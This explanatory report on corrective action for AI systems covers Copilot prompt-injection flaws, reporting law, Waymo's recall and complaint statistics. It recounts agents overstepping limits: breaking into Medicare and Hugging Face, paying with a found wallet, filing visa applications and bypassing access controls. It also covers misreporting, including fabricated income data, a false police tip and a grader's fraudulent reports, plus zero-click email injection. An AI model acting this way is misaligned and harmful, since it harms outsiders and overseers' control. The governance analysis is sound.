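Aim Security, a startup, found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private emails, files and chats, even if the recipient did not click on anything. Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*.

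Aim discovered the flaw, which it named EchoLeak, in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports instead that an urgent fix was ready in April but Microsoft delayed it after the discoveries in May. The accounts differ on whether customers had partial protection in the meantime. Aim published its findings on 11 June, once Microsoft had completed the repair.

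Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side". He said the delay was partly because the flaw was new, so it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. This is a good reason for a provider to decide in advance who handles security reports about its AI.

Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to act. According to heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, the company published its notice only for transparency. Customers learned of the weakness only after it was fixed, so they could not decide whether to restrict Copilot during those five months. An earlier public warning would have given them that choice, but it would also have helped attackers find the flaw.

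Outsiders also can't judge how good the repair was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives two possible explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own, which would call for a better way to separate sources. Or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway, which would call for a change in how the model responds to commands it identifies as malicious. Investigators would need records such as the documentation and change logs for Copilot's defences and the patch to find the root cause and measure the remaining risk.

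### Why a filter is only a correction

Further weaknesses that could make Copilot disclose data became public in October 2025 and in March, June and August 2026. Cato Networks' *ReLeak* (2026), published on 3 December 2026 by the team that discovered EchoLeak, describes three more attacks that begin with an email the recipient doesn't have to open. Microsoft had fixed one on 17 September and the others on 11 and 15 November. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers knew of no real-world use of these attacks, but that one of Copilot's documented safeguards against sending data out had failed. Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026) quotes the team as saying that "too little progress has been made".

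The series of discoveries in Copilot suggests that Microsoft's repairs blocked particular attacks without removing the weakness those attacks shared. It doesn't show that Copilot is less secure than its rivals, since researchers may examine a popular product more closely. When EchoLeak became public, the programmer Willison (2025) wrote that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen products.

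Gruss described that common cause as the use of trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". An employee's request and a stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should follow. A filter that recognises one malicious email is a correction in quality management terms, because it leaves this cause in place. Even if a filter stops 99% of the variations an attacker can write, one in 100 still gets through, so the hospital remains vulnerable, as it was at the start.

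Filters are still worth having. They can be deployed in hours, they stop attackers who copy a published method, and blocked attempts show the provider that someone is trying to attack the system. But closing the case once the filter works would be a mistake.

Removing the cause means redesigning the system. Gruss suggested either models that distinguish instructions from data more reliably or compulsory controls in the software around them. Willison's analysis suggests a simpler option, which is to remove any one of the three conditions this kind of theft requires: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. The hospital could have one assistant that reads outside email but cannot open patient records, and another that opens records but never reads outside email. But neither could answer an outside doctor's question about a patient, which may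 be the task staff most wanted help with.

Providers should also take preventive action when a weakness is found in another provider's product. Aim said it hoped publication would make vendors with similar products "wake up".

### How urgent is a weakness

The usual measure of severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), two copies of the public record for EchoLeak, list 9.3 (critical), while Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists 7.5 (high). A company that restricts every system with a flaw rated 9 or above would have restricted the affected system if it used the first score, but not if it used the second.

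Both scores assume an easy attack over the internet that needs no account and no action by the victim. They differ because the higher one also assumes that the attack reaches beyond the flawed component and that the attacker can alter some data. Under the standard formula, removing only the assumption about reach lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2, and removing only the assumption about altering data lowers it to 8.6. Experts can easily disagree about reach when an assistant reads email, files and chats on the user's behalf, because it is hard to say where the "component" ends.

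The score also falls if the victim has to act, so a data-exposing flaw that would otherwise rate 7.5 rates 6.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave 6.5 to SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that needed one click, while the firm that found it called it critical. TechRadar reports instead that Microsoft rated the flaw 10 out of 10. A lower score makes sense for ordinary software, because someone who has to open a strange file may become suspicious. But an assistant may fetch a malicious email while answering a routine question, as in the ReLeak attacks, so the user gets no warning.

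Evidence of active exploitation matters more than the severity score, because it shows that someone has the method and the motive. Without such evidence, many organisations use EPSS, a statistical estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) covers a Copilot flaw with a severity score of 9.3 but an estimated chance of exploitation of only 0.5%. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) covers a flaw with a severity score of 7.1 and an estimated chance of exploitation of 0.4%.

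The low estimates may be right, since both records list an official fix, but they are a poor measure of how dangerous the flaws were before the fix. The estimates also depend on attacks that someone has observed, and outsiders can see little of what happens inside a hosted service. The vulnerability database GCVE labels the software affected by EchoLeak "exclusively-hosted-service", meaning it runs only on the provider's computers. Customers have nothing to patch, and the provider may be the only one able to check for past attacks.

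Exposure is the number of people who can reach the weakness. Anyone can email the hospital's staff, but only a few employees can edit its training data. Access is what the AI system can read or do once someone has misled it. A basic CVSS score is least helpful for judging access because it describes the product, so it is the same for an assistant that can open only lunch menus and one that can open every patient's file. A customer can adjust the score for local conditions, but this requires knowing what the assistant can open. CVSS covers stolen weights or poisoned data only if the attacker used a particular software flaw.

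The hospital would do better to look first for evidence of exploitation, then at exposure and access, and use the severity score to choose between otherwise similar cases. Suppose someone finds that hidden text in a referral letter can mislead both the hospital's assistant and the model that flags urgent patients. The assistant could leak thousands of records, so the hospital should cut it off from outside letters the same day. The flagging model can't send anything out, but it could fail to flag a dangerously ill patient, so the hospital could have a doctor read the records of unflagged patients who arrived with outside letters.

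### Restricting a system before the facts are certain

Quick restriction has a price if the report turns out to be false. Suppose the hospital needs two days to check a report about its assistant. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the report is right and, if so, a 5% chance that an attacker will use the weakness before the check ends. A leak would cost the equivalent of 20,000 hours of staff time. The expected loss from waiting is

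0.30 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 300 hours

If switching the assistant off adds 200 hours of work a day, two days add 400 hours, which is more than the expected loss. Blocking only outside email might add 20 hours a day, or 40 in all. If that removes 90% of the risk, it cuts the expected loss by 270 hours and is clearly worthwhile. If the logs then show an attack in progress, the report is certainly right, and the chance of another leak within two days might be 50%. The expected loss rises to 10,000 hours, and the hospital should switch the assistant off at once.

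The probabilities are guesses, and a hospital could get a different answer by changing them. But a narrow restriction disrupts so much less than a shutdown that it can be justified on much weaker evidence. Providers should therefore build separate switches for outside content, outgoing messages and each connected database before they need them. Without these switches, providers can only leave the whole assistant on or turn it off in an emergency.

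Shutting down after every report would also let anyone disrupt the service by making one up. The hospital can limit this risk by having each restriction expire after a set time, such as 48 hours, unless testers reproduce the problem or find other evidence of it.

### Reporting deadlines

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software products, sets some of the shortest deadlines. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duties already cover products sold before then. The Act exempts medical devices, so it would not apply to the hospital's flagging model if that model counts as a medical device.

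Manufacturers must report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to TechTarget, severe incidents include events that compromise sensitive data or introduce malicious code. The EU's Code of Practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets separate deadlines for the largest general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk.

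| | Exploited weakness, Cyber Resilience Act | Severe incident, Cyber Resilience Act | Serious cybersecurity breach, Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the company learns of | The exploitation | The incident | Its model's involvement |
| First report | 24 hours | 24 hours | 5 days |
| Next report | 72 hours | 72 hours | At least every four weeks until resolved |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix is available | One month after the 72-hour report | 60 days after resolution |
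| Status | Law | Law | Voluntary code |

The Cyber Resilience Act treats a weakness as exploited only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has abused it without the system owner's permission, according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). A researcher's demonstration therefore does not count. Microsoft repaired the ReLeak flaws after the reporting duties began, but it would not have had to report them as exploited weaknesses if no attacker had exploited them. The EchoLeak flaw could likewise remain open for five months today without triggering this reporting deadline.

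This limit is reasonable in that a central list of unrepaired weaknesses would be valuable to attackers, and thousands of minor reports could bury the urgent ones. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that, in exceptional circumstances, national response teams may delay passing on information even about exploited weaknesses. But the limit also means that authorities may not notice a provider that repairs dangerous flaws too slowly. The deadline for the final report on an exploited weakness adds little pressure to repair it sooner, since it starts only when a fix is available.

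The Code of Practice's five-day limit applies when a company knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in a cyberattack or theft of model weights. The Code calls such theft exfiltration and defines it as "access or transfer" by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, so on a natural reading, a company can't wait for proof that an intruder copied the weights. However, the limit allows for exceptional circumstances, and the law firm Latham & Watkins says the Code leaves open the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

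The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires these providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm "if possible" and has assessed and reduced the related systemic risks, so a theft of model weights can count as resolved even if the thief still has them.

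All these deadlines depend on when a company becomes aware of the problem. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns that, under the Cyber Resilience Act, a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period, just as an engineer's discovery can. A manufacturer whose support staff don't recognise a security report could use up most of its 24 hours before an engineer reads it.

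## Safety incidents and near misses

Safety incidents, and near misses that avoid harm only by chance, are usually too rare to monitor with a control chart, so an organisation has to decide which of them justify action after a single case.

### When one event is enough

A death is the clearest trigger for corrective action, because the next failure could be just as bad. A single event can also be strong evidence that a system is less safe than its provider believed. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice at most once in a million conversations, and a case occurs in the first 10,000. If the claim were true, the chance of seeing a case that early would be at most about 1%.

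This reasoning works best for events that the provider named in advance. If the provider watches for 100 kinds of rare event, each with a 1% chance of turning up early by luck, the chance of seeing at least one is 63%. If the harm is severe, the provider may still be right to act, but it should be slower to conclude that its original estimate was wrong.

The harm an event causes depends partly on luck. Suppose the laboratory's change of units makes the hospital's model miss urgent patients, and one in 30 of those patients dies while the others recover because a nurse notices them in time. If only a death triggers action, the model will miss 30 patients on average before anyone investigates. If missing any patient in immediate danger triggers action, the investigation starts with the first case the hospital discovers.

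For agents, the damage done is an even poorer guide to whether corrective action is needed. An agent that gets around one website's access controls and copies harmless statistics could get around another's and copy medical records. Bypassing access controls is therefore a better trigger than the value of the data copied.

### The AI Act's definition and deadlines

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. A malfunction or other incident involving an AI system counts as serious if one of these outcomes results from it, whether directly or indirectly:

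- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters because many high-risk systems only advise people. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025, and the Commission published a draft that September. One of the draft's examples of indirect causation is an AI system that analyses a medical image wrongly and so leads a doctor to make a harmful decision. On that reading, a provider still has a duty to report when a person made the final decision.

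Article 73, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the deadlines for providers of high-risk systems.

| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are outer limits. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The first report can be incomplete, and the authority has seven days after receiving it to take appropriate measures.

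The periods start when the provider or, "where applicable", the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the hospital knew about a death for a week before telling the provider, the provider might have only three days left. A provider should therefore set a deadline in its contracts for customers to report incidents, and give them a contact who can act on the reports.

For AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Deaths and injuries fall under the EU's device regulations. If the hospital's model counts as a device and a patient dies after it fails to raise a flag, the manufacturer reports the death under those regulations. If the model systematically misses minority patients, the AI Act may require a report as well. Whoever takes the hospital's call at the provider needs to know both reporting routes.

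### Why reporting and repair need separate triggers

Whether to report an incident and whether to repair the system depend on different facts. An authority needs to hear about a death even if the system that contributed to it has been switched off, leaving nothing to repair. A near miss may call for an urgent repair even if no law requires a report.

Article 73 also puts the steps in an order that a company could misuse. After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. A company that waited until it had reported to start repairs could leave a dangerous system running for up to 15 days, which would mean about two more injuries if the fault injured one patient a week. The general duty to correct a faulty system immediately, once it applies, will not depend on a report, so a provider should start containing the harm as soon as it suspects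 a cause. However, it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that might affect the later search for causes.

Separate triggers also make people more willing to report. If every report automatically suspended a service, ward staff who depended on it would have a reason not to report a doubtful case. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "Detection and triage", "Investigation, mitigation, and response" and "External reporting" as separate parts of its process for critical safety incidents.

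Notifying the people affected needs its own trigger. When an agent breaks into someone else's system, only that system's owner can fix the vulnerability it used. The owner needs to know at once, even if the AI company has not yet worked out why its agent did it.

### Why the law misses most near misses

Under the AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm or a breach of rights. If the hospital's model fails to flag a dying patient and a nurse notices in time, that is not a serious incident on a natural reading. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also covers incidents that "might have led" to a death or a serious deterioration in health, so the same near miss could be reportable if the model is a medical device, but not if it is another kind of high-risk system.

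There is a reasonable case for the narrower rule. Nearly every error could have caused harm in some imaginable circumstances, so minor reports could bury urgent ones here too. Harm is also easier to define than the possibility of harm, and it is unfair to fine a company for missing a deadline if it could not tell that the deadline applied.

A near miss provides much the same information about a fault as an injury does, and provides it earlier. Civil aviation handles the volume of near-miss reports and the fear of blame by keeping the reports away from the regulator. In the United States, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for AI could accept reports that no law requires, remove the names and publish the patterns. It would work less well where a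 few large companies produce most of the incidents, because readers could easily guess which company a report was about.

An organisation needs a definition of a near miss that its staff can apply without much thought. For the hospital, it could be any case where the model did not flag a patient who then needed emergency treatment within 24 hours. For an agent, it could be any attempt to use a password, payment method or system that nobody had given it, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

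### Waymo's school-bus recall

US vehicle safety law can require a recall when a defect creates an unreasonable risk, even if nobody has been hurt. For example, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The software defect could cause a car to slow or stop for a bus and then drive past it, as Coglianese (2026) explains in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

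Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed the recall on 10 December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 3,067. A recall under US law can consist of a software update, so it need not take cars off the road. Waymo's filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Near misses were therefore enough to start both the repair and the official process.

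The repair does not seem to have been enough. On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the update had worked and what caused the later violations. The inquiry is not a finding that the repair was inadequate, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025.

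A majority of violations after the update is weaker evidence that it failed than it may seem, because the period after the update was probably much longer than the period before it. Suppose the cars committed two violations a week for 13 school weeks before the update and one a week for 35 school weeks afterwards. The update would have halved the rate, yet 57% of the violations would have come after it. The size of the fleet and the number of people looking for violations may have changed too. The total number of incidents is not public, so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures. Even a halved rate would be a poor result, though, because the people at risk are children crossing the road.

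Waymo's defence that it has had no school-bus citations since March is also weak evidence. Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires someone to record the violation and pursue it. A better measure would be violations per thousand encounters with a stopped school bus, which Waymo could presumably calculate from its cars' recordings.

Waymo's statement suggests that citations continued until about March, roughly four months after the update. If so, checking the repair after three months, the shorter of the two periods in the Global Harmonization Task Force's examples, would probably have revealed the problem in February. NHTSA opened its inquiry almost nine months after that. A narrower restriction might also have been possible in the meantime, such as keeping the cars off school-bus routes at the start and end of the school day.

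### AI agents that exceeded their permission

The violations in Atlanta and Austin happened in front of witnesses. In 2026, several AI agents did things that only their developers' logs fully recorded, and the developers often took months to read them. Most of these agents were in training or testing and not on sale, but they had live internet access, so they could affect outsiders much as a deployed system can.

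One early case involved a small German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents made their first successful edit on 24 May. A moderator noticed in June and began deleting the pages, and backup pages then appeared. Visits from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. Someone at OpenAI had probably noticed by then, but the company did not acknowledge its role until 5 September. It explained that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", using "misalignment" to mean models pursuing aims nobody intended. A company that classifies such conduct as research may never treat it as an incident with a reporting deadline.

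The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the incident does not fit neatly into either category. The agents defaced a hobbyist's site, a minor harm, but they had also found a communication channel their developer had not approved, which could matter a great deal in another setting. OpenAI filed an incident report with the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but would not say when the report had arrived.

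In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then searched its earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour and found the intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to the Australian parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data.
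- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the agency in charge of Medicare, Services Australia, uses for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.

The news reached the prime minister's office and the government's cybersecurity coordinator nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. But the portal's weakness had been open to anyone for at least 88 days when Services Australia confirmed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but later accepted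 that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised for the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of this delay. If Article 73's 15 days had applied from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it. Faster detection would have saved more time, because OpenAI apparently did not know for the first 54 days, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that period.

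OpenAI began publishing such cases on 16 September, under the voluntary policy described in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) summarises the first six. In one, a model in training left notes 27 times telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. In another, a model used exposed passwords without permission to look for a Californian county's income figures, failed to find them, and made them up. OpenAI decides which cases to publish, so the collection can't show how common such behaviour is.

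The total had reached 19 a month later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most cases dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website after getting around controls that had at first blocked it. Another found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online on 26 June and used the wallet for an unauthorised payment, which OpenAI discovered in September.

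Anthropic had a similar delay. One of its test models submitted a visa application through the US State Department's public website in May and another 19 in August. Anthropic discovered them in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The department had not processed any of the applications. Because the model used an ordinary public form, an alarm designed to detect break-ins would not have caught them. An Anthropic model also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. By 5 December Anthropic had revised its process for testing models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026).

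| Case | Event | Company aware | Outsiders told | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and school buses | Video led to an inquiry in October 2025 | By October 2025 | Recall filed 10 December | Update finished 17 November; new inquiry a year later |
| OpenAI, wiki | 24 May to 22 June 2026 | Probably by 21 June | Public confirmation 5 September | Editing stopped 22 June |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | Internet access blocked in training and tests, date unpublished |
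| OpenAI, cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June 2026 | September | Mid-October | Same as for Medicare |
| Anthropic, visa applications | May and August 2026 | Late September | 8 October | Test process revised by 5 December |

### Warnings that were already in the logs

Some of the agents' own records contained near misses that could have triggered corrective action. The Medicare agent had failed to get restricted data elsewhere before it turned to the portal. If that blocked attempt had paused the run, the break-in might not have happened. The agent that took the hospital-bed data repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its actions might not be ethical, and the one that used the wallet questioned whether it had permission.

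A monitor that reacted to every such remark would be hard to operate. OpenAI's search covered billions of runs, and a monitor that wrongly flagged only one run in a million would produce 1,000 false alarms for each billion. But the response to an alarm can be as small as pausing one run until someone has looked at it, which is much less disruptive than suspending a model that a hospital uses. An AI company can therefore use a far more sensitive trigger during tests than a deployer can in daily work.

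Automated graders are not reliable for this. The grader in the hospital-bed case marked some of the agent's responses wrong and others right, but didn't consistently object to how the agent had obtained the data. On 6 October, another of OpenAI's graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings. A monitor therefore needs some checks that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as a list of the addresses an agent may contact.

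### What governments demanded

The White House responded to Anthropic's disclosure on 9 October. Its task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and then remedy any harm. It also expected concrete safeguards to keep the failures from recurring, which quality management calls corrective action. The task force called the process "not optional", but Curi and colleagues observe that its statement did not make clear how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

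The demand could cover the near misses that the AI Act leaves out, because it applies to "incidents" without requiring harm. But the statement did not define an incident. Taken literally, the term would include every wrong answer from a chatbot, so companies will have to decide for themselves what counts. "Immediately" is also ambiguous when a company discovers an event months after it happened, as Anthropic did. Anthropic told the State Department within about two weeks of discovering it, but more than four months after the first application.

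The European Commission has clearer powers, because it can now enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, the Commission can first demand documents, test a model itself and order the company to reduce a risk. Before issuing an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the company can offer binding commitments. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

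A recall would have done little about the Medicare break-in. The agent was internal, so the Commission had no copy on the market to recall, and removing OpenAI's public models from Europe would not have stopped the company's tests. An order to cut test agents off from the live internet would have addressed the problem directly. A recall makes more sense if a model that customers already use shows the same behaviour and its provider can't contain it. Regnier did not say what would count as an extreme case.

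### Withdrawing agents or fixing faults

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called on companies to withdraw open-ended agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. The companies have preferred targeted fixes. OpenAI says it has tightened its security controls, blocked live internet access during training and testing, improved its grading, and extended its monitoring to all test runs and all reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, presented new internal measures to Australian parliamentarians in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

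The variety of the incidents favours withdrawal. Agents broke into websites, spent someone else's money, invented data and passed each other messages, so a fix for one problem may not prevent the next. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested in September that the incidents may share a cause in training, where graders reward cheating they fail to notice. If Bengio is right, better grading will help future models but will not remove the behaviour from models already trained. Slow detection also favours withdrawal, because when a fix comes three months after an incident, similar incidents can happen in the meantime.

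The best argument for targeted fixes is that the reported agents mostly worked under conditions that customers don't have. The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Withdrawing those public models would have taken a useful product from many people without preventing the break-in, whereas blocking internet access during tests removes the route that the agent used. Companies might also disclose fewer incidents if they had to withdraw a product each time they disclosed one. And they have sometimes gone beyond narrow fixes. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold while it added safeguards.

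Which side is right depends largely on how often agents exceed their permission in ordinary use, and the published cases don't give that rate. A company could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of customers' runs. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one run in a million, it would have to review about three million runs, using a method that misses nothing, and find no cases. If it reviewed 3,000 runs and found none, it could rule out only a rate above one in 1,000, which would still allow up to 1,000 incidents a day at a million runs a day.

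Until such figures exist, restricting what agents may do is easier to defend than either leaving them alone or withdrawing them all. An agent could read and draft freely but need a person's approval before paying, submitting an official form or using a password it has found. This would have stopped the wallet payment and the visa applications, though perhaps not the Medicare break-in, which needed no password. The company should withdraw the agents if customers' agents keep doing the same kind of thing after a fix. It should write that condition down before it releases the fix, because afterwards it will have a reason to treat each new case as an exception.

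## User complaints and appeals

People who use an AI system, or are judged with its help, sometimes notice a fault before its provider does. They may complain or appeal a particular decision. An organisation can settle each case individually without asking whether the system itself needs fixing. To use complaints as a trigger for corrective action, it has to review them together and account for the people who never complain.

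### From complaint to trigger

The same complaint often goes to several places. The NHS guidance *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* tells health and care organisations in Great Britain to report concerns through their own risk-management process, to the developer, and to the medical regulator's Yellow Card scheme. If each recipient opens its own file, one nurse's complaint can look like three unless the files share a reference number.

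Reviewers should sort each complaint by severity on the day it arrives, because a report of grave harm can't wait for a monthly count. They should then find the output the person is complaining about and the version of the system that produced it. Suppose a patient complains on 20 March about a letter that the hospital's AI assistant drafted on 3 March, and the provider installed a new version on 10 March. A reviewer who goes by the date of the complaint will blame the wrong version. If the provider is testing two versions side by side, even the date of the letter isn't enough to identify the right one. The complaint form should therefore attach the output and the version number automatically, with the user's consent.

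The organisation assigns each complaint to a category, such as "left out information", and divides the number in each category by the number of requests. If complaints double while requests triple, the complaint rate has fallen by a third. The organisation can plot this rate on a control chart or track it with a CUSUM, as it does with errors.

### Why the number of complaints misleads

Complaints can rise even when a system has not got worse, and growth in use is only one reason. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), which explains how to find problems in reports about medicines, also lists publicity about unfounded fears, schemes that prompt patients to report, and duplicate reports. AI providers face similar distortions. For example, complaints could triple overnight if a company replaced a long complaint form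 with a button.

Dividing by the amount of use doesn't solve this, because people have become more willing to complain about the same faults. Drug regulators often look at the mix of reports instead. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares how large a share of the reports about one medicine concern a particular side effect with the same share for other medicines. An AI provider can compare two versions of a model in the same way:

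PRR = (a / A) / (c / C)

Here A is the number of all complaints about the new version, and a is the number of those complaints that are of one type. C and c are the same counts for the old version. A ratio of 1 means this type makes up the same share of complaints about both versions.

Researchers conventionally treat a result as a signal if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. If the two shares were equal, chance would produce a chi-squared that high about one time in 22. *Osilodrostat Safety Profile*, a study of a drug for Cushing's syndrome, calls these conditions Evans' criteria, after the statistician Stephen Evans. Researchers still use them in studies including *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, which examines antibiotics.

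### Comparing two versions

Suppose the provider of the hospital's assistant serves many hospitals, and some complain that its summaries leave out test results.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million | 2 million |
| All complaints | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Complaints about missing test results | 20 | 75 |

Complaints about missing results have almost quadrupled. The rate per million requests has risen from 20 to 37.5, a factor of 1.9. The PRR is 5% divided by 2%, or 2.5, and chi-squared is about 15, so the comparison meets all three conditions.

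The PRR is higher than 1.9 because other complaints became rarer, falling from 980 per million requests to about 710. An improvement elsewhere can make an unchanged fault look worse. More dangerously, the PRR can fail to show a general decline. If a new version doubled every kind of fault, every kind of complaint might double too, and each PRR would stay at 1. The provider needs the rate per request to detect a general decline, and the PRR to check whether one type of complaint stands out when people have become more willing to complain about everything. Neither measure helps much if a news story prompts complaints about one fault, but the provider can then look separately at complaints made before the story appeared.

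The customary cut-off of 2 can also be too high. The European Medicines Agency reports that a threshold for the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval works better alone than combined with a minimum for the ratio itself. It warns that setting this threshold above 1 could miss real but modest risks. In the example, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.1, so a threshold of 1 for the lower end also gives a signal. Suppose a much larger provider receives 450 complaints about missing results out of 15,000, compared with 200 out of 10,000 for the old version. The PRR is only 1.5, but the lower end of its interval is about 1.3. A cut-off of 2 for the PRR would miss this increase, however much evidence the provider collected.

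To reduce false alarms, the agency prefers to raise the minimum number of reports rather than the ratio. If 100 types of complaint were tested and none had really changed, two or three would still show an increase with a chi-squared above 4 by chance, though the other conditions would remove some of them. The antibiotics study therefore also corrected statistically for making many comparisons.

The timing of these methods is harder to copy from medicine, because an AI provider may replace a model within weeks and need daily counts. Studies of the methods have tested monthly summaries, according to the European Medicines Agency, although regulators sometimes check more often. The agency also notes that signals are less likely to be genuine the longer a medicine has been on sale, so an AI provider has reason to use its most sensitive thresholds just after an update.

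A signal is only a reason to investigate. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, a review of such methods, warns against using them to establish causes or calculate how common a side effect is. The 2.5 in the example doesn't mean that the new version leaves out results 2.5 times as often. But the assistant's provider can run the same records through both versions several times, which a drug regulator can't do with a patient. If the old version leaves out the same results equally often, the update isn't the cause.

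### Reports that should bypass the count

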